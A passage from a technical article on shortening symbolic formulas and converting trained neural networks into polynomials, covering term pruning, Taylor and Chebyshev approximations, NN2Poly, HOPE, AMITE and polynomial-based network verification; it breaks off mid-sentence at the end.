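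Greedy removal deletes the term whose removal increases the error least, measures the remaining terms again, and stops when any further deletion would push the total error past the tolerance. For 20 terms this takes at most 210 checks. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) describes two earlier methods that work similarly but choose what to delete at random. One deletes random subexpressions and keeps each deletion that doesn't change the predictions, and the other allows a set loss of accuracy. Montazerin and colleagues also prune their networks greedily.

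Neither approach can remove a cancelling pair, because deleting either half alone does great damage. That requires testing terms in groups. A constructed formula on $[-1,1]$ shows the difference:

$$x^2+0.008x^4+0.007x^6+3\sin(0.1x)-0.3x.$$

With a worst-case tolerance of 0.01, the three methods give different results.

| Method | What is left | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot threshold of 0.01 | $x^2+3\sin(0.1x)-0.3x$ | 0.015 |
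| Greedy removal | $x^2+0.008x^4+3\sin(0.1x)-0.3x$ | 0.007 |
| Pairs, then greedy removal | $x^2+0.008x^4$ | 0.0075 |

The one-shot threshold exceeds the tolerance because the two small terms it removes add up to too much. Greedy removal stays within the tolerance but keeps the sine and the straight line, which differ by at most 0.0005. Only testing terms in pairs shows that these two can be removed together.

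Testing all groups soon becomes impossible, since 20 terms form about a million of them. Pairs are manageable, at 190, and for the root-mean-square error they need no separate evaluations. Let $m_{ij}$ be the average of $t_i(x)\,t_j(x)$ over the interval. Deleting terms $i$ and $j$ together then causes an error of

$$\sqrt{m_{ii}+m_{jj}+2m_{ij}}.$$

For the sine and the straight line, $m_{ii}$ and $m_{jj}$ are both about 0.03 and $m_{ij}$ is about −0.03, so the two terms almost cancel. For a larger group, we can add up all the entries for its members in the same table of averages and take the square root. A program can therefore look for strongly negative entries and first test the groups that contain them.

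### Swapping parts that give similar outputs

Deletion is not the only way to shorten a formula approximately. A program can also replace a long subexpression by a shorter one with nearly the same outputs. Aldeia, Olivetti de França and La Cava (2024), in *Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing*, do this without any list of algebraic rules. Their program builds a table of subexpressions as it works:

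1. It evaluates a subexpression on the training data, which gives a list of outputs.
2. It turns this list into a key of 256 bits. Each bit records whether the list's product with a fixed list of random numbers is positive.
3. If the table already has an entry under this key, and the outputs are within a tolerance of 0.01, it substitutes the shortest expression in that entry.
4. If the key is new, it stores the subexpression for later.

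The keys make the search fast because similar lists tend to get the same key. If two lists, treated as vectors, form an angle $\theta$, any one bit of their keys matches with probability $1-\theta/\pi$. The chance that all 256 bits match is about 87 per cent at 0.1 degrees, 24 per cent at 1 degree and 0.3 per cent at 4 degrees. Angles don't depend on size, so $x$ and $2x$ always share a key, and the separate distance check has to distinguish them. In Aldeia's thesis, the measured angles between the original and substituted outputs averaged between 1 and 2 degrees, with extremes of about 4.

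In one run on data about the resistance of yacht hulls, the table grew to 5,144 entries. Some entries were ordinary algebra, such as replacing $x_5\cdot x_5$ by $x_5^2$ and $\log(e^{x_2})$ by $x_2$. Others held only for the training data, such as replacing $\max(x_5^2,x_0)$ by $x_5^2$ because the square was always larger there. The program also dropped terms from sums in which another term was far larger. This can make the formula inaccurate if a different part of it subtracts the large term, because the dropped terms may then be most of what is left. An outer function can also enlarge the error, because the tolerance applies to the subexpression rather than to the whole formula.

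Aldeia and colleagues tested the method inside an evolutionary search for formulas. They used six data sets with 308 to 1,503 rows and 5 to 13 inputs, on subjects such as airfoil noise, concrete strength and house prices. A bottom-up version started simplifying from the smallest subexpressions, and a top-down version started from the whole formula. They ran each version 30 times per data set, refitting the constants after every simplification. Compared with runs from the same random seed without simplification, the median squared error on unseen data was 18 per cent lower for the bottom-up version and 20 per cent lower for the top-down version. When each data set was tested separately, the improvement was significant on only three for the bottom-up version and only one for the top-down version.

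Simplification did not significantly change the median size of the formulas (+2.4 per cent and −2.1 per cent). Aldeia and colleagues suggest that it freed up space, which the search then filled with more useful terms. The final formulas did contain fewer nested and hard-to-read functions, according to a score that penalises them. The reported median drop in that score is more than 100 per cent, which is impossible for a positive number, so only the direction is informative.

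Despite the null result on size, the method could still shorten a trained network's formula, because no search follows to fill the space that simplification frees. Simplifying only at the end would be a closer test, but Aldeia and colleagues had not yet tried it. There is one hint in the yacht data, where the smallest formula found with bottom-up simplification had 9 nodes and a squared error of 1.98, compared with 15 nodes and 2.08 without it.

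## When can a Taylor series stand in for a unit?

After deletion and merging, the formula may still contain tanh, sigmoid or other activation functions. A polynomial can replace such a unit if it closely approximates the unit for every pre-activation the sampling interval allows. In the small example, one term was enough because the tanh unit's pre-activation stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Taylor's theorem gives the number of terms needed for other ranges.

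### Choosing the degree

If a function $g$ has $n+1$ continuous derivatives, then for any expansion point $a$,

$$g(u)=\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{g^{(k)}(a)}{k!}(u-a)^k+\frac{g^{(n+1)}(\xi)}{(n+1)!}(u-a)^{n+1},$$

where $g^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative and $\xi$ is some point between $a$ and $u$. The sum is the Taylor polynomial of degree $n$, and the last term, the Lagrange remainder, is its error. The theorem does not say where $\xi$ lies, but a bound on the derivative makes this unnecessary. Suppose that $|g^{(n+1)}|$ never exceeds $M$ on the unit's range, and that no pre-activation is further than $r$ from $a$. If the unit has output weight $v$ and its share of the tolerance is $\tau$, a degree $n$ is high enough when

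$$|v|\,\frac{M\,r^{n+1}}{(n+1)!}\le\tau.$$

We can compute $r$ from the weights. If every input is between −1 and 1, the pre-activation $b+\sum_i w_ix_i$ is at most $\sum_i|w_i|$ from $b$ and at most $|b|+\sum_i|w_i|$ from zero.

For tanh, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU, $\ln(1+e^u)$), the rule is simpler when the series starts at zero. The derivatives that matter are largest there, so the error is never larger than the first non-zero term left out. The series for tanh is

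$$\tanh u=u-\frac{u^3}{3}+\frac{2u^5}{15}-\frac{17u^7}{315}+\frac{62u^9}{2835}-\dots$$

Stopping after $u$ therefore causes an error of at most $|u|^3/3$. For the unit $1.2\tanh(0.2x)$, the bound is 0.0032, close to the 0.00315 found by direct calculation.

The table gives the largest $|u|$, rounded down, for which the rule guarantees an error of at most 0.01 when the output weight is 1.

| Degree | tanh | Sigmoid | Softplus |
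|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 1.98 | 2.10 |

Each time the degree rises by two, the gain is smaller. At $u=0.5$, well inside the range for degree 7, the degree-7 polynomial for tanh gives 0.4621, correct to four decimals.

### Choosing the expansion point

A large bias can make zero a poor point to expand about. In the two-unit network that approximates $x^2$, one unit is $-14.9\tanh(0.3x+0.66)$, and its pre-activation runs from 0.36 to 0.96. If each unit is allowed an error of 0.005, half the total tolerance of 0.01, a series about zero needs degree 15. A series about the midpoint, 0.66, only has to be accurate within 0.3 of that point, so degree 4 is enough.

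The other unit is the mirror image, so its series starts at −0.66. When the two are added, the odd powers cancel:

$$f(x)\approx-0.005+1.032x^2-0.031x^4.$$

This is nearly $x^2$, but deleting the last term would cause an error of 0.031, three times the tolerance. The formula $x^2$ itself stays within about 0.005 of the network. Reaching it requires refitting the coefficient of $x^2$ when deleting the $x^4$ term.

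### Where more terms make things worse

At $u=2$, raising the degree of the tanh polynomial does not help. The true value is 0.96, but the polynomials about zero give:

| Degree | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at $u=2$ | 2.0 | −0.7 | 3.6 | −3.3 | 7.9 | −10.3 |

The curve of tanh is smooth at 2, so a plot doesn't show why its Taylor series about zero diverges there. A Taylor series converges only within its radius of convergence, which is the distance from the expansion point to the nearest complex number where the function breaks down (a singularity). Since $\tanh u=\sinh u/\cosh u$, and $\cosh(iy)=\cos y$ is zero at $y=\pm\pi/2$, the singularities of tanh nearest to zero are at $\pm i\pi/2$. Its series about zero therefore converges only for $|u|<\pi/2\approx1.57$.

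For sigmoid and softplus, the nearest singularities are at $\pm i\pi$, so their radius is twice as large, about 3.14. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) derives the softplus radius from Euler's identity, since $1+e^{i\pi}=0$ and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Sao studies how far one training step can go before a series model of the network's error becomes unreliable, but the same limit applies to a softplus unit.

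Moving the expansion point along the real line can help a little. The nearest singularities of tanh are 1.70 away from 0.66, compared with 1.57 away from 0.

Sine, cosine and the exponential have no singularities, so their series converge everywhere, though often too slowly to be useful. Matching $\sin(9x)$ to within 0.01 on $[-1,1]$ takes a Taylor polynomial of degree 25 around 0, and its largest term exceeds 1,000 in magnitude before the terms cancel.

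### A polynomial from one hidden layer

Once every unit has a series, the whole network becomes a polynomial. *Towards a mathematical framework to inform Neural Network modelling via Polynomial Regression* gives an explicit formula for its coefficients when there is one hidden layer. The network computes

$$z=v_0+\sum_{j=1}^{h}v_j\,g\Big(b_j+\sum_{i=1}^{p}w_{ij}x_i\Big).$$

Replacing $g$ by its Taylor polynomial about zero turns each unit into a sum of powers of its pre-activation. The multinomial theorem then multiplies out each power. In the $n$-th power of a sum, the product that contains the bias $m_0$ times and each $w_{ij}x_i$ exactly $m_i$ times appears $n!/(m_0!\,m_1!\cdots m_p!)$ times. The $n!$ cancels the one in the Taylor series. Collecting everything that multiplies $x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_p^{m_p}$, a term of total degree $t$, gives

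$$\beta=\sum_{j=1}^{h}v_j\sum_{n=t}^{q}\frac{g^{(n)}(0)}{(n-t)!\,m_1!\cdots m_p!}\;b_j^{\,n-t}\,w_{1j}^{m_1}\cdots w_{pj}^{m_p},$$

where $q$ is the degree of the Taylor polynomial. The constant term also includes $v_0$.

For example, with $q=3$, the expansion of $\tanh(0.1+0.3x_1+0.2x_2)$ has an $x_1$ coefficient of $0.3-0.1^2\times0.3=0.297$ and an $x_1x_2$ coefficient of $-2\times0.1\times0.3\times0.2=-0.012$. Without the bias, the $x_1x_2$ term would vanish, because the Taylor series of tanh around 0 has only odd powers. So a tanh network with one hidden layer needs biases to multiply two inputs.

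Units can also be combined to approximate a given polynomial. *Understanding Two-Layer Neural Networks with Smooth Activation Functions* (2025) shows that, with one input, the Taylor polynomials of $m+1$ units can be combined into any polynomial of degree $m$, provided that those Taylor polynomials are linearly independent. The error is the units' combined Taylor remainders. Networks with quite different weights can therefore approximate the same polynomial.

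### How well the one-layer formula works

The 2021 paper tested the coefficient formula on networks trained on 200 samples from random quadratic polynomials in three inputs. It compared tanh, sigmoid and softplus; Taylor degrees 3, 5 and 7; hidden layers of 4 and 10 units; and inputs scaled to $[0,1]$ or $[-1,1]$, with 500 runs per setting. The error was the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of the polynomial obtained from the formula, so a badly trained network could still have a low error.

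Softplus always gave the smallest errors and tanh the largest, which is consistent with their radii of convergence. Scaling to $[-1,1]$ worked better than scaling to $[0,1]$, probably because it keeps pre-activations closer to zero. Four units did slightly better than ten. Higher Taylor degrees lowered the average error a little but made results much more variable, as one would expect if some pre-activations fall where the series diverges.

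Another test was whether the polynomial resembled the one that generated the data. Four softplus networks, each with four units, learned the same quadratic data in two inputs and differed only in their random seed. All four fitted the data acceptably, but their polynomials had different coefficients, all far from the original ones. Ordinary polynomial regression, which fits the coefficients directly to the data, came much closer. The four surfaces were similar where there was data and completely different further out.

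Some of the discrepancy may come from converting the coefficients back to the original units. The inputs had a standard deviation of 1 but could be centred as far from zero as ±10. If the scaled input is $(x-10)/3$ and the coefficient of its squared term is off by 0.01, then in the original units the coefficient of $x^2$ is off by about 0.001, that of $x$ by 0.02, and the constant by 0.11. A polynomial can therefore match a network closely even when its individual coefficients are unreliable.

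### Deeper networks and the number of terms

Morala and colleagues extend the method to any number of layers with NN2Poly. The first layer works as before, and each of its units becomes a polynomial in the inputs. A second-layer unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of these polynomials, so it is also a polynomial. NN2Poly substitutes this polynomial into the activation function's Taylor series, multiplies out, and passes the result to the next layer.

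Most of the work is finding all the products that contribute to a given term. For instance, $x_1^2x_2x_4$ can come from $x_1^2$ times $x_2x_4$, from $x_1x_2$ times $x_1x_4$, or from several other products. The program lists these combinations once for each pattern of exponents and reuses the list for other terms with the same pattern, such as $x_2x_3^2x_5$, because they split up in the same ways.

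The degree multiplies at every layer. Four hidden layers with Taylor polynomials of degree 3 give a polynomial of degree $3^4=81$. More generally, *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (2025) proves that $L$ layers of degree-$d$ polynomial activations produce a polynomial of degree at most $d^L$. With $p$ inputs, a polynomial of degree $Q$ can have up to

$$\binom{p+Q}{Q}=\frac{(p+Q)!}{p!\,Q!}$$

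terms, including the constant.

| Inputs | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 95,284 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 56 | 34,826,302 |
| 54 | 55 | 1,540 | 29,260 | about $2\times10^{38}$ |

NN2Poly therefore discards every term above a chosen degree, usually 2 or 3, at each layer. Morala and colleagues justify this by observing that the coefficients of higher-degree terms tend to be close to zero in practice. This doesn't bound the error, so the finished polynomial still needs to be checked against the network.

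### Keeping pre-activations in range

Small pre-activations matter more in a deep network because an error in one layer feeds into the next. NN2Poly keeps them small by requiring, during training, that the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights, including its bias, sum to 1. If the inputs are between −1 and 1, the first layer's pre-activations are too. The outputs of tanh also stay in that range, so the same limit holds in every later hidden layer. The output layer needs no constraint when it has no activation function.

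This keeps tanh inside its radius of convergence, but it does not make a short series accurate. At $u=1$, the cubic polynomial gives 0.67 instead of 0.76. The same argument does not cover softplus, because its value at 1 is 1.31. Repeating the calculation shows that pre-activations could reach $\ln(e+6)\approx2.17$ in the seventh layer, which is still inside softplus's larger radius.

Morala and colleagues tested the constraint on data generated from $4X_1-3X_2X_3$ with a little noise. They trained one network with the constraint and one without, each with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units, and extracted a polynomial of degree 3 from each. With the constraint, the polynomial's predictions closely matched the network's. Without it, the polynomial's outputs ranged from roughly −1,000 to 1,000, while the network's stayed within about ±0.5. The range of the pre-activations widened from layer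 to layer in the unconstrained network and narrowed in the constrained one.

They then trained ten constrained networks on the same kind of data and averaged the coefficients. The two largest averages were for $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$, the terms in the original formula. We should expect some additional terms even from a perfect network, because if scaling shifts $X_2$ and $X_3$, their product also produces terms in $x_2$ and $x_3$ alone.

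A small network can still yield a useful polynomial without the constraint, though a less clear one. Morala, in *Introduction to nn2poly*, uses the same formula with two hidden layers of ten tanh units and no constraint. The coefficients of $x_2x_3$ and $x_1$ are again the largest, at −2.32 and 0.75. The next largest are 0.58 for $x_1x_2^2$ and −0.47 for $x_2^2x_3$, although the original formula has no cubic terms. Someone who saw only the polynomial would have trouble telling which terms belong to the original formula.

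### Depth, real data and slower training

The choice of activation function involves a trade-off between how well the network learns and how closely a polynomial matches it. In another experiment, Morala and colleagues trained constrained networks with 1, 3, 5 or 7 hidden layers on quadratic data in five inputs, with 20 runs per configuration. The polynomials matched all the networks well. The error grew somewhat with depth for tanh, while for sigmoid and softplus it was smaller and tended to fall with depth. But only the tanh networks learned the data satisfactorily. The errors for sigmoid and softplus may be small partly because those networks had learned so little, since a nearly flat function is easy to approximate.

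The polynomials also followed the networks closely on real data. For Boston house prices, predicted from 13 inputs, the largest coefficients had plausible signs, positive for the number of rooms and negative for the crime rate. However, a cubic polynomial in 13 inputs has 560 terms, and Morala and colleagues plot only the 20 largest.

The other data set, Covertype, has 54 inputs describing plots of forest, and each plot has one of seven cover types. Polynomials of degree 1 and degree 2 predicted the same type as the network for 99.3 per cent of the test plots. Those of degree 3 matched it for only 95.3 per cent, despite having 29,260 terms per cover type. Morala and colleagues attribute the drop to the error growing faster outside the range where the series works. The degree 1 polynomials, with 55 terms per cover type, are the better choice here.

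It also exposed a fault in the network. The elevation coefficient for aspen forest was negative, although aspen typically grows on high plains and mountains. The network had not predicted aspen for any test plot.

The constraint slows training. The software package by Morala and colleagues applies a slightly looser version that lets the absolute weights sum to less than 1. After each batch of training data, it shrinks any set of weights whose absolute values sum to more than 1. In their example with five inputs, the network made almost no progress for about 200 of its 900 passes through the data, then learned well. The method is therefore best suited to networks that one can train with the constraint. For an existing network with large weights, one can use the rule for choosing the degree to find which units a series can still replace.

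### Expanding the whole network at once

Instead of expanding each unit, one can differentiate the entire network at a chosen input and write down a single Taylor polynomial. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, do this by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. For one intermediate value $z$ between the input $x$ and the output $y$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2y}{dx^2}=\frac{d^2z}{dx^2}\frac{dy}{dz}+\Big(\frac{dz}{dx}\Big)^2\frac{d^2y}{dz^2},$$

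and similar formulas hold for higher derivatives. HOPE arranges them in a matrix for each layer, so one backward pass produces all orders together.

In one test, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on $(x_1^2+x_2)/2$ and expanded it to degree 2 at three points. After dropping small terms, they got:

| Expansion point | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | $0.55x_1^2+0.51x_2$ |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | $0.53x_1^2+0.45x_2$ |
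| $(-0.5,-0.5)$ | $0.50x_1^2+0.48x_2$ |

Comparing several expansion points is a useful check, because a true quadratic has the same expansion everywhere. However, some of the dropped terms were not negligible, such as $-0.07x_1x_2$ and $-0.05x_1$ at $(-0.5,-0.5)$.

HOPE was also faster than Autograd, a standard tool that differentiates repeatedly. It computed ten derivatives of a ten-layer network with one input in 0.19 seconds, while Autograd took 5.4 seconds. With two inputs, Autograd ran out of memory at the eighth derivative.

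But HOPE's published rule for several intermediate values omits mixed derivatives, which describe how two of these values jointly affect the output. For example, if $y=(z_1+z_2)^2$ with $z_1=z_2=x$, then $y=4x^2$ and its second derivative is 8, but the rule gives 4. The rule is still correct for networks with one hidden layer, because the output is a plain sum over the units and the mixed derivatives are zero. In deeper networks they are generally nonzero. Xiao and colleagues show close matches for several networks, but a polynomial from HOPE still needs to be checked against its network, and part of the time HOPE saves may come from omitting these derivatives.

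*A Quasilinear Algorithm for Computing Higher-Order Derivatives of Deep Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2024) works in the opposite direction, carrying the derivatives forward from the input with Faà di Bruno's formula, the general chain rule for higher derivatives. With a single input, each unit needs only its own derivatives with respect to that input, so no mixed terms arise and the result is exact even for deep networks. The running time grows with $n$ times the number of ways to write $n$ as a sum of positive whole numbers (42 ways for $n=10$). The running time of repeated automatic differentiation grows exponentially with $n$.

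None of these methods can expand a ReLU unit whose pre-activation crosses zero, because ReLU has a corner there and its Taylor series on either side is a straight line. Polynomials fitted over a range of inputs avoid this problem. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derive least-squares polynomials for networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks, and normally distributed inputs. Quadratic polynomials accounted for over 95 per cent of the variation in the outputs of a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. But with 784 pixels as inputs, each quadratic has up to 308,505 terms, so they study patterns in the coefficients instead of reading the formula.

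## Which polynomial fits best over a whole interval?

A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near its expansion point, but a simplified formula has to be accurate across the whole sampling interval. Another polynomial of the same degree can usually fit the whole interval better.

### Four quadratics for one curve

The Taylor polynomial of degree 2 for $e^x$ about zero is $1+x+x^2/2$. Its error is only 0.0002 at $x=0.1$, but 0.218 at $x=1$, an endpoint of the interval $[-1,1]$.

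The minimax polynomial has the smallest worst-case error of all polynomials of its degree. Its error reaches its largest size at $n+2$ or more points, where $n$ is the degree, and changes sign from each point to the next. For $e^x$ on $[-1,1]$ at degree 2, the largest error is about 0.045, reached near $x=-1$, $-0.44$, $0.56$ and $1$. No general formula gives the coefficients, so programs find them by repeated adjustment, usually with the Remez algorithm.

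The least-squares polynomial, which served for refitting in the small example, minimises the root-mean-square error instead.

A Chebyshev expansion writes the function as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, $T_n(x)=\cos(n\arccos x)$. Despite the cosine, these are ordinary polynomials:

$$T_0=1,\quad T_1=x,\quad T_2=2x^2-1,\quad T_3=4x^3-3x,\quad T_4=8x^4-8x^2+1.$$

They all stay between −1 and 1 on the interval. The coefficient of $T_k$ is

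$$c_k=\frac{2}{\pi}\int_{-1}^{1}\frac{f(x)\,T_k(x)}{\sqrt{1-x^2}}\,dx,$$

or half of this for $k=0$. For the exponential,

$$e^x=1.266+1.130\,T_1+0.271\,T_2+0.044\,T_3+0.005\,T_4+\dots$$

Stopping after $T_2$ causes an error of at most 0.050, the sum of the remaining coefficients. The error reaches this size at $x=1$, where every $T_k$ equals 1.

| Polynomial | Formula | Worst-case error | Root-mean-square error |
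|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | $1+x+0.5x^2$ | 0.218 | 0.067 |
| Least squares | $0.996+1.104x+0.537x^2$ | 0.082 | 0.027 |
| Truncated Chebyshev | $0.995+1.130x+0.543x^2$ | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| Minimax | $0.989+1.130x+0.554x^2$ | 0.045 | 0.031 |

The gap between Taylor and minimax widens as the degree rises. The University of Iowa's *Best Approximation* lists both errors for $e^x$ up to degree 9, where the Taylor polynomial's is about 500 times larger. It also gives a general bound on the minimax error on $[a,b]$:

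$$\frac{\big((b-a)/2\big)^{n+1}}{(n+1)!\,2^n}\,\max_{a\le x\le b}\big|f^{(n+1)}(x)\big|.$$

This is the Lagrange bound for a Taylor polynomial about the midpoint, divided by $2^n$.

The choice depends on whether the tolerance applies to the root-mean-square error or the worst-case error. The least-squares polynomial minimizes the root-mean-square error by definition. For the worst-case error, the truncated Chebyshev series is nearly as good as the minimax polynomial and easier to compute. An even simpler method is to evaluate the function at the zeros of the Chebyshev polynomial $T_{n+1}$ and find the degree-$n$ polynomial that matches it at those points. For $e^x$ at degree 2, this takes three function values and gives a worst-case error of 0.056.

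The Taylor coefficients are worth keeping too if the next step is to recognise a named function. The values 1, 1 and ½ suggest an exponential, which would be hard to recognise from the fitted values 0.989, 1.130 and 0.554.

### Shortening a polynomial by economization

Chebyshev polynomials also offer a better way to shorten a long Taylor polynomial than deleting its highest term. The method, called economization, subtracts a multiple of $T_n$ that cancels the highest term, $a_nx^n$:

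$$P_{n-1}(x)=P_n(x)-\frac{a_n}{2^{n-1}}\,T_n(x).$$

Subtracting $a_nT_n/2^{n-1}$ from a polynomial $P_n$ removes its highest-degree term, $a_nx^n$, where $T_n$ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $n$. The lower coefficients shift slightly, and $P_n$ changes by at most $|a_n|/2^{n-1}$ on $[-1,1]$. Simply deleting $a_nx^n$ would cause an error of up to $|a_n|$. No polynomial of lower degree comes closer to $P_n$ on this interval, because $T_n/2^{n-1}$ has the smallest maximum absolute value there of all degree-$n$ polynomials with leading coefficient 1. Buchanan (2022) proves this in *Chebyshev Polynomials and Economization of Power Series*.

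The two-unit network that imitates $x^2$ is a good test. Expanding its units gave $-0.005+1.032x^2-0.031x^4$, whose last term was too large to delete. Since $x^4=x^2-\tfrac18+\tfrac18T_4$, economization replaces $x^4$ by $x^2-\tfrac18$. The result is

$$1.001x^2-0.001,$$

with an error of only about 0.004. So the parabola appears without any separate refitting.

One can repeat the step as long as the total error stays within the tolerance. Buchanan starts from the degree-6 Taylor polynomial for $xe^x$, whose error on $[-1,1]$ is 0.0016, and sets a tolerance of 0.01. Two rounds reduce the degree to 4 and raise the error bound to 0.0045. Deleting the two highest terms instead would give an error of 0.052. A third round would raise the bound to 0.027, so Buchanan stops at degree 4.

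Another interval $[a,b]$ requires rescaling the input to $[-1,1]$ first. Removing the highest term then introduces a maximum error of $2|a_n|\,((b-a)/4)^n$, which shrinks as the degree grows only if the interval is shorter than 4.

### Beyond the reach of the Taylor series

The Taylor series of tanh about zero diverges for pre-activations beyond $\pi/2$, but fitted polynomials have no such limit. Sanchirico, Jiao and Nataraj (2020), in *AMITE*, derive polynomials with exact formulas for both the coefficients and the error, valid on any chosen range $[-V,V]$. They start by writing tanh as a mixture of sine waves:

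$$\tanh v=\int_0^\infty\frac{\sin(\xi v)}{\sinh(\pi\xi/2)}\,d\xi.$$

Replacing each sine by its Taylor series and integrating term by term gives the usual Taylor series for tanh. The trouble comes from the fast waves, those with large $\xi$, because a truncated series follows a sine for only a few oscillations. AMITE therefore leaves these waves out and stops the integral at a cut-off $\tau$. For a polynomial of degree $2M+1$,

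$$\tau=\frac{\big((2M+3)!\big)^{1/(2M+3)}}{V},\qquad \alpha_{2m+1}=\frac{(-1)^m}{(2m+1)!}\int_0^{\tau}\frac{\xi^{2m+1}}{\sinh(\pi\xi/2)}\,d\xi,$$

where $\alpha_{2m+1}$ is the coefficient of $v^{2m+1}$. The error is the contribution of the missing waves plus that of the truncated sine series, and both have exact expressions.

With $V=2$ and degree 7, the formula gives

$$\tanh v\approx0.867v-0.140v^3+0.0151v^5-0.0010v^7.$$

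At $v=2$ the AMITE polynomial gives 0.97, close to the true 0.96, while the Taylor polynomial of the same degree gives −3.3. But the AMITE polynomial is less accurate near the centre, where its slope is 0.867 instead of 1, and its error at $v=0.5$ is 0.046. A truncated Chebyshev series of degree 7 stays within about 0.003 of the true value on the same range. AMITE is therefore more useful for analysing errors than for making a short polynomial as accurate as possible.

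AMITE also uses plain powers of $v$. Trefethen (2017), in *Chebyshev series*, advises against ever computing with them on an interval, because their sensitivity to small errors grows exponentially with the degree. With $V=20$ and degree 51, some AMITE terms exceed a million at $v=20$, even though the terms sum to about 1. Sanchirico and colleagues computed the coefficients to 450 digits. Polynomials short enough to read rarely have this problem.

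### What to do with ReLU

A ReLU unit whose pre-activation crosses zero has no Taylor series at the kink. One can split the interval there and write an exact formula for each side, but with one input and ten units this can produce eleven pieces, and the number grows much faster with several inputs.

The alternative is a single polynomial that rounds off the kink. For pre-activations between $-r$ and $r$, the minimax quadratic is

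$$\max(u,0)\approx\frac{u}{2}+\frac{u^2}{2r}+\frac{r}{16},$$

with a worst-case error of $r/16$. Raising the degree helps only slowly. Lecture notes from the University of Colorado (2025) give a bound for functions of limited steepness, such as ReLU, that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whereas for smooth functions the error falls faster than any power of $1/n$. With $r=1$, an error of 0.01 takes a polynomial of about degree 14. If the output weight is large, splitting the interval may be the only practical choice.

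AMITE also gives exact coefficients for ReLU, but it is not the most accurate option here either. With $V=1$, its degree-4 polynomial is off by 0.106 at the kink, while the minimax quadratic is off by 0.0625.

### Testing Taylor polynomials on springs

*NN-Poly* (Zhu, Jing and colleagues, 2022) converts trained networks into polynomials layer by layer, much as Morala and colleagues do, by taking derivatives at zero input. Derivatives at one point do not generally give the least-squares polynomial, as the example of $e^x$ shows, but *NN-Poly* describes its result as least-squares optimal. It also treats the Taylor series of a ReLU unit as equal to the unit itself, which is true only on one side of the kink.

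Their tests used three simulated systems, in each of which a network learned to predict the next position and velocity from the current ones.

- For a damped linear spring, the extracted polynomial matched the coefficients of the true equations. Its predictions were still less accurate than those of a polynomial fitted directly to the data, and going beyond degree 2 helped little.
- For a spring with a nonlinear magnetic force, the error did not settle until degree 4. The extracted polynomial then predicted as well as the network and better than the directly fitted polynomial.
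- For a weight swinging on a spring in two dimensions, the error also kept falling until about degree 4, and the extracted polynomial again predicted accurately.

The second result is surprising because no polynomial can fit the training data better than the least-squares polynomial of the same degree. The directly fitted polynomial may have overfitted, or the two polynomials may have had different degrees. Zhu and colleagues also propose adding physical laws, such as conservation of energy, as extra polynomial equations, but leave testing this to future work.

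### Carrying a guaranteed error through the layers

To rule out large errors between sample points, a Taylor model pairs a polynomial $p$ with an error interval $I$, so that the function's value lies in $p(x)+I$ for every $x$ in the box. *ReachNN* (2019), a method for checking machines controlled by neural networks, uses this form to bound the network's output, but builds the polynomial differently, as described below.

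For a network, the calculation goes through one layer at a time:

1. Form each unit's weighted sum by adding the incoming polynomials and error intervals.
2. Find the range of the resulting pre-activation, and choose a polynomial for the activation function with a bound on its error over that range.
3. Substitute one polynomial into the other.
4. Drop the terms above a chosen degree, and widen the error interval by the most they could contribute.

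Take $\tanh(\tanh(0.5x))$ on $[-1,1]$, keeping terms up to degree 3. The inner unit is $0.5x-0.0417x^3$, give or take 0.0042. The outer unit passes on this error without enlarging it, and its own series adds at most 0.0028. Dropping the terms above degree 3 adds another 0.0096. The result is

$$0.5x-0.083x^3\pm0.017.$$

The actual worst-case error is 0.015, so the guarantee is quite tight. In deeper networks, each layer's error widens the interval the next layer has to cover, and these intervals can grow very quickly.

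Sanchirico and colleagues tested this on 60 tanh networks with 3 to 7 layers, three inputs and up to 50 units per layer. They bounded each network's output for input intervals of width 0.01 to 2. Ordinary Taylor models often gave infinite bounds because accumulated errors pushed pre-activations past $\pi/2$. Models built from AMITE polynomials gave tighter bounds and worked on wider intervals. The AMITE models also handled four ReLU networks, each with one hidden layer of 12,000 units, in an average of 264 seconds per network. The AMITE bounds are only as reliable as the numerical search used to find each polynomial's largest error.

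In another test, they used AMITE to check whether a network built in hardware matched its design. They fitted a replica to 250 noisy outputs, converted both the replica and the design to polynomials, and compared the coefficients. Polynomials work here because reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but not its polynomial. Over 1,890 runs with up to 125 hidden units, a check took less than 7 seconds on average. The tester must know the intended weights, because the replica's fitting starts from them.

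Other verification tools use Bernstein polynomials, which need no derivatives and so work for ReLU. On an interval rescaled to $0\le t\le1$, a Bernstein approximation of degree $n$ is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}f\!\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)\binom{n}{i}t^i(1-t)^{n-i}.$$

The weights multiplying the function values are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial stays between the smallest and largest of those values. For ReLU on $[-1,1]$ at degree 2, the formula gives $(1+x)^2/4$. This never falls below ReLU, but it is 0.25 too high at the kink, four times the error of the minimax quadratic.

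*ReachNN* approximates the whole network with such polynomials. *POLAR* (2021) works layer by layer and can use either a Taylor or a Bernstein polynomial for each unit. Its successor, *POLAR-Express* (2023), tries both and keeps the one that gives the smaller overestimate. *BERN-NN* (2022) gives every unit an upper and a lower polynomial, so the true output always lies between the two.

### Averaging over Gaussian inputs

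If the distribution of the inputs is known, one can fit the least-squares polynomial to that distribution. Belrose and Rigg do this without sampling any data, by assuming Gaussian (normally distributed) inputs. Suppose that a network with one hidden layer computes

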